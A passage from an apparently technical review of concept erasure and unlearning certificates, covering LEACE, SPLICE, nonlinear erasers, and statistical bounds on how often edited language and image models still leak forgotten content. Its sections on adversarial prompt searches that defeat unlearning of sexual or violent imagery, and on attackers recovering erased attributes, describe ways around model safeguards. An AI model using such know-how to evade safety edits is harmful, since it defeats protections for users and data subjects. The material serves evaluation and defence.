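The terms with a bar measure information among people with the same s or the same y. Simply rewarding I(y; ŷ) in training would also reward I(s; ŷ), which the penalty is meant to reduce. The objective therefore measures usefulness within each group of s, where the attribute is constant and cannot help predict y.

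For some measures of usefulness, they derive the best independent version of the data directly. Their solution moves each group's data to a common distribution, the Wasserstein barycentre, while moving the points as little as possible overall. With a single test score and two groups of equal size, it replaces each score with the average of the two groups' scores at that rank, so medians of 60 and 40 both become 50. In the Gaussian example, the barycentre version of p is p − 0.8s.

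They prove that no other version of the data that is independent of s keeps more information about any target, provided each group's data have a smooth enough distribution. But their measure assumes that the reader of the new data also knows s, and can therefore undo the move without losing any information. For a reader who doesn't know s, the full loss remains, which is the error of 0.64 in the example with y = p.

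### Linear guardedness

A developer can edit the representation from which a model computes its output, instead of making the output itself independent of an attribute. This also works for concepts that have no column in the data. For example, a network might encode gender across hundreds of internal features, and the developer can look for it using only a set of examples labelled by gender.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, settle for a weaker property than independence, called linear guardedness. A representation x is linearly guarded against a concept s if no linear predictor of s achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. They prove that this is equivalent to two simpler conditions:

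- Every class of s has the same average representation.
- Every feature in x has zero covariance with s.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average representation. If all classes share the same average, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so its loss can't be lower than that of the best constant predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight in the right direction to the best constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy loss.

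Guardedness limits how low a predictor's loss can be, but the predictor can still be accurate. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a single feature equals 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so the feature is linearly guarded against gender. Yet guessing "woman" when the feature is positive and "man" when it is negative is right 90% of the time. Training with a convex loss would not find this rule, because the few large errors outweigh the many small gains.

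### The LEACE formula

Many linear maps give zero covariance, including one that sends every input to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

The formula works from right to left:

1. x − μ subtracts the average representation μ.
2. W whitens the result, which makes the features uncorrelated with variance 1. It is the inverse square root of the features' covariance matrix.
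3. Π keeps only the directions in which the whitened features covary with s.
4. W⁺ reverses the whitening.

LEACE subtracts the result from the original x. Erasing a concept with k classes removes at most k − 1 dimensions. The developer needs labels for s to estimate the covariances, but not to apply the map to new inputs.

If s is a single number, the LEACE formula subtracts from each feature the part that a regression on ŝ would explain, where ŝ is the best linear prediction of s from x. In the two-feature example, s is itself one of the features, so ŝ = s and the pair (s, p) becomes (0, p − 0.8s). This is the independent predictor from the start of the section.

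The order of operations matters. If the developer revokes the column s before applying LEACE, only p remains, ŝ is 0.8p, and LEACE subtracts p completely, because nothing left in the data separates the part of p that reflects s from the part that doesn't. LEACE usually removes a much smaller share of a representation with hundreds of dimensions.

### Gender in BERT

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the last layer of BERT, an early language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

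They also measured bias in the profession classifier. For each profession, they compared the share of women with the share of men whom the classifier identified correctly, then took the root mean square of the differences across professions. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representation, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. About two thirds of the improvement was lost, although the representation was still guarded.

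A likely reason is that guardedness makes the average score across all women equal to the average across all men. The bias measure compares women and men within a profession, where guardedness does not require these averages to be equal.

### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept from one layer doesn't stop a network from using it elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit LEACE to the layers in order, because each erasure changes the inputs to later layers. To erase parts of speech from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older method removed 360 and still left some of the information.

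They scrubbed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from LLaMA and Pythia language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model relies on part-of-speech information. With SAL, an earlier linear eraser that ignores correlations between features, the loss rose to 3.24. An experimenter using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

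LEACE probably also does some damage beyond erasing the target concept. The loss of the largest Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20, but a model that predicts from token frequencies alone would have a loss of 2.66. Losing information about which words are nouns or verbs should not make a model worse than one that ignores context.

Scrubbing inserts a map before each layer but leaves the network's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can remove the maps and recover the original model. The experiment tested a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests that use much narrower ones and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

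### Attackers outside the guarantee

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests LEACE on photographs of faces, using representations from four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the attribute scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

A linear predictor of the erased attribute scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE guarantees this score, so the score is not evidence that the erasure works on other data. On new photographs, linear predictors averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, and small neural networks between 0.86 and 0.90.

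The slight linear leakage comes from estimating averages and covariances on a finite sample. He et al. show that the squared length of the remaining difference between group averages is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples used for fitting. Halving the difference therefore takes about four times as many examples. More data would not help against the neural networks, which can use differences between the groups that remain even when their averages are equal.

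*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that linear predictors can also recover the concept if a developer chains two of them. Suppose a representation has two dimensions, with women's biographies in the top right and bottom left quadrants and men's in the other two, arranged so that both groups average zero. A linear classifier with four labels can identify the quadrant, and a second one can predict gender from that label. Each label's score is linear in the representation, but choosing the label with the highest score is not a linear operation. A language model makes the same kind of choice when it picks a token from its vocabulary.

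They tested this on BERT representations of biographies, after applying an earlier linear eraser called RLACE. Classifiers trained to reveal gender through the labels they assigned needed only four to eight labels to recover almost all of the gender information. This is a worst case, since no developer would normally train a classifier for that purpose. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish two professions revealed much less in their predictions.

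Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the predictions of a two-label classifier reveal no more about a binary concept than the guard allows, provided the guard is against predictors that apply a hard threshold. LEACE guards against convex losses, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it. In the single-feature example above, the covariance with gender is already zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A two-label classifier with its threshold at zero would still reveal gender 90% of the time.

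### Leakage within task groups

He and colleagues also studied a hospital that shares representations of chest radiographs so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Chest tubes are strongly associated with pneumothorax. In their dataset of 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

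A recipient who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess whether a patient has a tube without any image. The hospital can control only the additional information in the representation, which is how well it separates patients with a tube from those without one when they have the same diagnosis. He et al. call this conditional leakage.

Linear guardedness over all patients provably conflicts with linear guardedness within each diagnosis. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over those without, because 88% of the first group and 11% of the second show a pneumothorax. Guardedness over all patients requires these two averages to be equal. A linear eraser can make them equal only by making the score useless for diagnosis or by making it depend on the tube among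 patients with the same diagnosis.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE greatly weakened the linear pneumothorax detector but still left tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A common audit, which checks whether an attack on the representation beats a guess based on the diagnosis alone, would have missed this. Across all patients, the attack scored 0.804 after LEACE, while the guess scored 0.886.

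Even a representation that is fully independent of the attribute s can reveal s to someone who knows the target y. In an example from He and colleagues, y and s are two independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation is independent of s, but anyone who learns y can work out s. Xu and Strohmer's definition would accept this representation as an output. If y and s are associated, a representation that is independent of s but still useful for predicting y must leak information about s to someone who knows y.

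Their alternative, TC-LEACE (the last column of the table), is a single linear map that the hospital applies to every image, whatever the diagnosis. The map removes the covariance between the representation and the tube within each diagnosis group but keeps the association between diagnosis and tube. This recovered about three quarters of the linear detector's lost performance. It barely changed how well the strongest attackers found tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, because those attackers include neural networks and TC-LEACE is also linear.

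The medical result comes from one pair of attributes, and only about 100 images per fitting sample showed a tube without a pneumothorax. On the face photographs, usefulness improved mainly for strongly associated pairs. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had chosen in advance.

### Erasers that keep task information

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, an eraser designed to address the damage to the task. It sets the representation's covariance with s to zero and leaves its covariance with a task label y unchanged. Among the linear maps that do both, SPLICE changes the representation least. It requires that, after whitening, no direction that covaries with y lies in the subspace of directions that covary with s.

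Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if the developer then refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, because both methods discard the same directions. SPLICE can improve on LEACE only if the classifier is refitted with such a penalty or stays frozen, as the output layer of a language model usually does.

They tested the frozen case on Llama models with prompts about people in various professions. They wanted to erase stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but keep facts, such as waitresses being women. Each number below is the factor by which one more point on a stereotype or fact score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

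| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both erasers removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model, but it increased the factor by more than half on the two Llama 2 models and reduced it by about 30% on Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues say that SPLICE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

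SPLICE doesn't prevent conditional leakage. It keeps the linear signal for the task and enforces guardedness over the whole population, so the conflict that He and colleagues proved applies to it whenever the task and the attribute are associated.

### Nonlinear erasers

Kernel methods extend linear erasure to nonlinear information by mapping the representation into a much larger space of nonlinear features and applying linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against attackers who are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, is designed to make the representation fully independent of the attribute. It trains an encoder to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only under independence. It alternates this training with a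 step that refines the representation. The problem has no closed-form solution and is harder to optimise than linear erasure.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder and a decoder together in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. The encoder produces the erased representation, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from that representation and the concept's value. If the reconstruction is perfect, the erased representation must contain all the information in the original that the concept's value doesn't supply. Simai and colleagues prove that if the erased representation is also independent of the concept, no other independent representation computed from the original retains more information.

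On BERT representations of biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74% while reducing a classifier's accuracy at recovering gender to about 56%, which they describe as roughly chance. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it had access to the profession labels. The erasure was less complete on a LLaMA model, where gender accuracy was still around 63%.

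The theorem requires perfect reconstruction and independence over the whole population, and training on a finite sample guarantees neither. Simai and colleagues bound how much useful information is lost when reconstruction is imperfect, but this bound doesn't limit how much of the concept remains. They also assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which is false in their main experiment because profession and gender are associated in the biographies. In a simulation, small violations of this assumption caused only small losses.

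*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information can survive perfect erasure and constructs an eraser. The eraser requires that the representations take only finitely many values and that their distribution is known, which may be hard to estimate from a small sample.

Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that, without some knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker and leave the rest of the representation intact. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form.

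## Certifying how often a model still produces a concept

Erasing a concept from a representation limits what someone can read from the representation, but people who want a concept removed often care more about what the model produces. A behavioural certificate is a statistical upper bound on how often a model still produces a concept, over a stated distribution of inputs. Unlike certified removal, it involves no comparison with a retrained reference. An auditor runs the model many times, counts how often the concept appears, and calculates how high the true rate could be.

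### Counting leaks in sampled answers

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed an early version for language models. The auditor draws many answers to one prompt, and a judge, assumed to be perfect, decides whether each answer reveals the unlearned information. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence limits for a proportion, turns the number of leaks into an upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks. If none of 1,000 answers leaks, the bound is 0.46% at 99% confidence.

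A bound this low still allows leaks over many queries. If the true rate were 0.46%, there would be a 99% chance of at least one leak in another 1,000 answers.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that almost every unlearning method they tested on three benchmarks leaked sharply more as the number of sampled answers grew. Sampling occasionally picks the first token of a forgotten answer, and the model then completes the rest with high confidence. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, but deployed models usually sample.

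One test question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. With greedy decoding, three unlearned models produced irrelevant text, but at least one of 64 sampled answers from each contained the correct number, 669. A model retrained without the forgotten articles also produced 669 in a sampled answer, though it may have guessed a number close to 666. A behavioural certificate counts such guesses as leaks, so even perfect retraining may not reduce the rate to zero.

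*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) instead derives a bound on exact memorisation from the model's internal representations. Exact memorisation is the share of positions in a forgotten text at which the model's most likely next token is the true one. The bound is based on the dependence, measured by HSIC, between the next token and the model's representation of the preceding text. If the two are independent, the model does no better than a baseline guess. The bound closely followed the measured share even in models with 7 billion parameters. Because exact memorisation depends only on the most likely token, a model with a low value may still leak the text when its output is sampled.

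### Attack success grows with the search

Developers usually test unlearning in image generators by searching automatically for prompts that still produce the concept and reporting the attack success rate. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show how much this rate depends on the number of queries. They tested three versions of SD-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, each edited by a different method to stop it producing sexual images. With 100 queries, the attacks never succeeded. With 10,000, average success rates were 8%, 65% and 60%, and the highest rates in five repetitions were about 20%, 80% and 80%. The success rates had not levelled off for any of the three models.

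A very small leak probability could explain such a rise. If a search counts as successful when at least one query leaks the concept, a constant chance of one in 10,000 per query gives a success rate of 1% after 100 queries and 63% after 10,000. A certificate that limits the probability per query holds however long an attacker searches, but a persistent attacker can still succeed even if that limit is very low.

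### A certificate for text-to-image models

A text-to-image model first converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then generates an image from the embedding and random noise. Mansi and colleagues certify the model's behaviour on a neighbourhood of embeddings around a prompt that names the concept:

{x + Ua : ‖a‖ ≤ r}.

Here x is the prompt's embedding, the columns of U are directions related to the concept, and r limits how far the embedding may move. The auditor also chooses a probability distribution over this neighbourhood. The goal is to bound the probability that an embedding drawn from this distribution, combined with fresh noise, produces an image that shows the concept.

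The measurement has four steps:

1. The auditor moves the embedding of a concept-related prompt by a random distance along a concept direction.
2. An embedding classifier judges whether the moved embedding still carries the concept.
3. If it does, the edited model generates an image from it.
4. An image classifier judges whether the image shows the concept.

Mansi and colleagues bound the overall probability that an image shows the concept by adding the rate at which the search loses the concept to the rate at which images show it when the search keeps it. This sum is an upper bound because it counts every lost embedding as a leak. To each measured rate, they add the error rate of the classifier that measured it, plus allowances for sampling error in both that rate and the classifier's error rate. They use a union bound to keep the chance that any of these four estimates is wrong by more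 than its allowance to at most 1%.

The sample sizes follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. Estimating a rate to within m, with failure probability q, takes ln(1/q)/(2m²) samples. For the embeddings, m = 0.005 and q = 0.001 require about 138,156 samples. Images take longer to generate, so Mansi and colleagues accept m = 0.015 and q = 0.004, which require about 12,270.

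Their worked example is SDXL-Turbo, a related model, before any unlearning, with violence as the concept.

| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Moved embeddings judged to have lost the concept | 0.268 |
| Images judged to show the concept | 0.158 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 0.134 |
| Error rate of the image classifier | 0.137 |
| Allowances for sampling error | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.737 |

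The last three parts add up to an error margin of 0.311, nearly twice the measured rate of violent images. Almost all of it comes from the classifiers, so more samples would barely reduce it. Even if an edit stopped every violent image, the bound would still be 0.579 unless the search or the classifiers improved.

The measured rate of 0.158 is also surprisingly low for an unedited model, since Mansi and colleagues chose the prompts from a collection known to elicit harmful images from models of this family. But they moved each embedding close to the embedding classifier's decision boundary, where embeddings probably express violence only weakly. If so, we can infer little from a low rate on them about how an edited model responds to an explicit request.

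### Whether the bound holds uniformly

Mansi and colleagues write that the bound "holds uniformly over the concept neighbourhood", but their definition and theorem only bound the average rate under the chosen distribution, which is a weaker claim. Suppose a model always produces the concept in a region with a probability of 1% and never produces it elsewhere. The average rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the region succeeds every time. A uniform guarantee must bound the rate at the worst point of the neighbourhood, and random sampling cannot do that without further assumptions about how the model behaves between the sampled points.

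The experiments also test a narrow neighbourhood. U is a single direction, taken from a linear classifier that separates concept-related prompts from neutral ones, so the auditor explores only one line through each of 600 prompts, in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The number of prompts limits the guarantee further. Each of the 600 prompts supplies about 230 of the 138,156 embeddings. Mansi and colleagues argue that the trials are independent because each uses a fresh random distance. That is correct if the prompts are treated as fixed, but the certificate then covers only those prompts. For new prompts from the same source, applying Hoeffding's inequality to 600 independent prompts raises the sampling allowance for the embeddings from 0.005 to about 0.076.

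### Certified bounds and measured attacks

Mansi and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, using artistic styles, harmful content and celebrities as the concepts. They report that the certified bounds exceeded attack success rates by 16.2% on average. Recalculating from their table gives an average attack rate of 20.0% and an average bound of 36.2% over all 90 comparisons, so the reported gap is in percentage points, and the bound is about 81% higher in relative terms. If only the strongest attack in each case is counted, the average gap is 11.4 points.

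They interpret the gap as leakage that the attacks missed. Some of it may be leakage, but an upper bound can exceed an attack rate simply because it includes a large error margin. In the worked example, the margin is 31 points, nearly twice the average gap.

In four of the 36 combinations of model, method and type of concept, an attack succeeded more often than the certified bound. For one method on artistic styles, the best attack succeeded 50.2% of the time, against a bound of 42.7%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the attack prompts come from a different distribution than the one the bound covers. Many of these prompts are meaningless strings, and Mansi and colleagues call them unrealistic. But an attacker does not need to write readable prompts, so a certificate that excludes such strings does not cover deliberate misuse.

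Some of the published bounds also look too low to have come from the formula. On SD-Turbo, the classifiers' average errors and the sampling allowances add up to about 0.167 before any leaks are counted, yet five of the 18 reported averages lie between 0.051 and 0.105. Either the classifiers did much better than average on those concepts, or the published figures omit part of the error margin.

An auditor can repeat this procedure without the training data or a retrained model, and it took about 25 minutes per concept on one GPU. The auditor must be able to feed embeddings directly into the model, which a public interface may not allow. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the auditor's choice of prompts, directions and distances, and the labels used to measure the classifiers' errors. A developer auditing its own model could get a low bound by testing mostly harmless embeddings.

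### Guarantees from a pair of proxies

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, keep retraining as the goal but do not need a retrained model to compute the update. Their proxies are simple statistical models of the data, which differ from the correlated features called proxies in earlier sections. One proxy describes all the training data and the other only the retained data. The difference between their predictions estimates how retraining would change the classifier:

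log q = log f + η(log p̂ᵣ − log p̂) + constant.

Here f and q are the class probabilities before and after unlearning, p̂ and p̂ᵣ are those of the full-data and retained-data proxies, and η sets the size of the change. For example, suppose the original classifier and the full-data proxy both give a picture a 90% chance of showing a vehicle and a 10% chance of showing an animal. If the retained-data proxy gives 60% and 40%, then setting η = 1 changes the classifier's probabilities to 60% and 40%.

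The guarantee concerns the average KL divergence from the ideal label distribution, the one that the retained data follow. Dine and Furon show that the divergence after unlearning equals

(divergence before) + Z(η) + η · (error of p̂ᵣ − error of p̂),

where each proxy's error is its own divergence from the ideal. Z comes from rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. It is zero at η = 0 and, with suitable proxies, stays at or below zero up to a value that a simple search can find. If the retained-data proxy is also closer to the ideal than the full-data proxy, the update cannot increase the average divergence. This guarantees only that the model gets no worse by this measure, and leaving it unchanged would satisfy the same inequality. A second bound drops the condition on the proxies but includes the original classifier's own error, which the update cannot reduce.

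The developer can only partly check the condition on the proxies. Retained examples have known labels, so the developer can measure which proxy predicts them better. Checking the condition on inputs like the deleted ones would require knowing what a model that never saw such data should predict. If the check on retained examples fails, the algorithm sets η to 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

In one experiment, an image classifier learned to separate vehicles from animals, and Dine and Furon then removed the aeroplanes. The table compares their most accurate proxy with fine-tuning on the retained data, which came closest to retraining among the six older methods.

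| | Original | Fine-tuned | Proxy method | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on deleted aeroplanes | 100% | 95.7% | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| KL divergence, deleted aeroplanes | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.48 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence, test images | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.062 | 0.0011 |

The divergences are measured from a retrained model, and the last column gives the typical difference between two retraining runs. The proxy method took 4.7% of the retraining time and came much closer to the retrained model than fine-tuning did, but its divergence on the aeroplanes was still nearly 50 times that between two retrained models. For about 41% of the deleted pictures, the outputs were still closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only an average over inputs, not individual pictures.

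An auditor with the proxies, the original classifier and held-out retained data can repeat the partial check and the search for η. The person whose data the developer deleted has to trust that the proxies also work for inputs like theirs. Dine and Furon argue that their theory covers several unlearning methods that adjust a language model's output scores, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

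### Testing language models without a retrained reference

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) investigated whether an auditor can recognise good unlearning without a retrained model. They trained small language models on invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, and built a reference by repeating the training without the four to forget. Nine models from five families, with five random seeds each, gave 45 test cases. The audit could not use the reference, but Yang and Yeung knew each model's history and could check whether the tests gave the right verdict.

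The most reliable test was a screen for remaining knowledge. It compares how well a candidate model and the base model, which was not trained on the forgotten facts, predict those facts in new wording. It makes the same comparison for similar facts that no model was trained on. The screen rejects the candidate if its improvement over the base model is larger on the forgotten facts. It rejected the original model, which still retained the facts, in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

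Passing the screen is weak evidence of forgetting, because the screen detects only clear signs of remaining knowledge. Just 28% of the models that passed were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent. The screen also needs enough comparison facts to reject anything. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight results into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. After correcting for up to 20 candidates per case, the test could not reject any of the 820 candidates, however much knowledge they retained. Using 16 never-learned facts solved this.

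Yang and Yeung then tried a stricter certificate, which required the model to have a low loss on the facts to keep and to return close to the original model after relearning the forgotten facts. With thresholds fixed in advance, the retrained reference passed the whole certificate in only one of 45 cases. In 41 cases, even the original model missed the threshold for the facts to keep, so the thresholds were unrealistic. Yang and Yeung replaced them with limits based on how much repeated retraining runs differ. The new version certified 38 candidates in 15 cases and certified none in the other 30. But 29 of the 38 belonged to the model family whose retraining runs varied most, and applying the strictest family's limit to every model left only four. Setting these limits also required retrained models, so an auditor without any could not calibrate the certificate this way.

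Tests based only on outputs can also miss suppressed knowledge. Yang and Yeung made copies of the original models that kept the facts meant to be forgotten but were less likely to state them. In 12 of 45 cases, such a copy passed every output-based test. They expect relearning to expose these copies, because a model that still has the knowledge should recover it almost immediately.

The identifiability theorem describes a limit that more queries would not remove. Suppose the retained data imply the forgotten fact in one situation but not in another. A retrained model would be able to produce the fact only in the first. If everything the auditor can measure is the same in both situations, no rule based on those measurements can choose the right model in both. This is the language-model version of the problem in which a remaining feature reveals a revoked one.

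The problem occurs on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. The retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, while never-learned answers had a loss of around 8. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in every run because none had a loss near 8, so Yang and Yeung's certificate abstains on TOFU.

The auditor in this scheme needs the base model, the original model, the forgotten data and permission to fine-tune the candidate models. The auditor must also trust that the developer supplied the genuine earlier models and did not design the unlearning to pass these tests. Yang and Yeung present the result as a way to choose among candidates and do not claim that it proves deletion or protects privacy. Their models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

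### An audit that the provider runs

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could give to someone who requested deletion. Their audit statistic compares how likely the original and the unlearned model are to give a particular answer:

G = average over the answer's tokens of (log-probability under the original model − log-probability under the unlearned model).

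A large G means that unlearning made the answer much less likely. A method counts as auditable if G separates the forget set from the retained set, as measured by AUROC.

When an unlearning method leaves little separation, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage, GapWiden, that pushes G above 6 on the forget set and holds it near 0 on the retained set. At G = 6, on geometric average, the original model gives the answer's tokens about 400 times the probability that the unlearned model does. GapWiden directly optimises the quantity that the audit later reports, so a good score confirms that the training worked but does not show that the unlearned model resembles a retrained one. If the retained data imply an answer, a retrained model might still give it a high probability and so have a small G.

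The large gap also makes it easier for outsiders to detect which data someone asked to delete. To hide the gap, the deployed system, GapVeil, drafts answers with the original model. It computes G for each draft, rejects drafts whose G is above a threshold and tries again with the rejected content words blocked. The unlearned model is used only as a detector, so the answers still come from a model that contains everything it learned from the deleted data.

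On TOFU, with the largest forget set and an 8-billion-parameter model, the average audit score over eleven unlearning methods rose from 0.944 to 0.997. The score for recalling retained facts rose from 0.631 to 0.955, as expected, since the original model now generates the answers. On the news part of MUSE, another benchmark, the audit score rose from 0.846 to 0.993, but recall of retained facts fell from 0.569 to 0.380. The forgotten and retained news articles share many names and phrases, so the filter also rejected correct answers about the retained ones.

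The provider computes the audit from two models that only it holds. A user can query the deployed system to see whether it repeats the deleted information, but cannot recompute G or confirm which models the provider used. An outside auditor with access to both models and the relevant data could recompute G, but would also need evidence that the provider runs the filter on every answer. Tiwary and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs can show that a provider ran a particular algorithm, though earlier work found that providers can forge records of training updates.

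Someone with access to both models could compare them to help extract the deleted data. Tiwary and colleagues therefore assume that the weights stay confidential and warn that using the method on open-weight models would carry severe privacy risks.

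## Non-convex losses and the loss of the proof

The proof for logistic regression needs a strongly convex loss. The loss of a deep network has many minima, regions that curve downwards and flat directions, so the proof does not extend to the network's weights. Behavioural certificates therefore measure the network's outputs.

### A loss with two minima

The following example, which is not from any paper, shows the problem in a model with a single weight w. Suppose each example's loss is (w² − 1)² + tw, where t depends on the example. Without the term tw, the loss would have two equally good minima, at w = 1 and w = −1. Let 1,000 examples have t = 0.001 and one more have t = −2. The total loss is then 1,001(w² − 1)² − w, which is lowest just above w = 1.

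Deleting the last example changes the total loss to 1,000(w² − 1)² + w, so retraining to the optimum gives a weight just below −1. The Newton step starts from the old weight and moves it by only 0.00025, to 0.99988, where the gradient residual is less than 0.001. If the loss were convex with the same curvature, a residual this small would mean the retrained weight was within about 0.0000001 of the Newton result. Here the two weights are about 2 apart, and noise scaled to the residual would not hide the gap.

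The two distributions of models may still be close. If training starts from a random weight and moves downhill, it ends in whichever valley it starts in, and the deleted example barely shifts the boundary between the valleys. Original training and retraining then each end near 1 about half the time. But we cannot establish this from the residual, because it is measured only at the point where training ended.

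### Curvature, early stopping and unknown constants

The Newton step also assumes that the loss curves upwards. In the example, the loss curves downwards between about −0.58 and 0.58. If training stops at w = 0.3, the loss decreases as w moves towards 1, but the Newton step moves w the other way, to about −0.07. This happens because the step is designed to reach a point where the gradient is zero, and the gradient is also zero at the maximum between the two minima. In a network, many weights can also change together without affecting the output, so the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero and no inverse.

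Developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, partly because this improves its performance on new data. In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list early stopping, non-convexity and the resources needed to compute the Hessian among the obstacles to second-order certificates for large networks.

The constants in the proof are another obstacle. For logistic regression, the second derivative of the loss changes at a known, moderate rate. In a network, the layers multiply each other's effects, and a product of ten weights that are each at most 3 can reach 59,049. An upper limit that holds for all allowed weights may therefore be very large. With the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the gradient can jump, so its rate of change has no finite upper limit.

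### How well influence functions predict retraining

Influence functions depend on the same assumptions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled the computation to language models with 52 billion parameters by approximating the Hessian, but being able to compute an estimate for a large model does not make it accurate.

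Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) found that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and a weak link between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour. The first two causes would harm a valid certificate, but the third would not, because two models with nearly the same distribution of weights also have nearly the same distribution of behaviour.

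Part of the difficulty is that the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions in language models approximate the "proximal Bregman response". Roughly, this is how a trained model would respond to a change in the loss on one example if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. Retraining from scratch does not impose this constraint.

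The most direct recent test is *Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026). They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carry a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. This let them verify that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked the sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always carry the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method.

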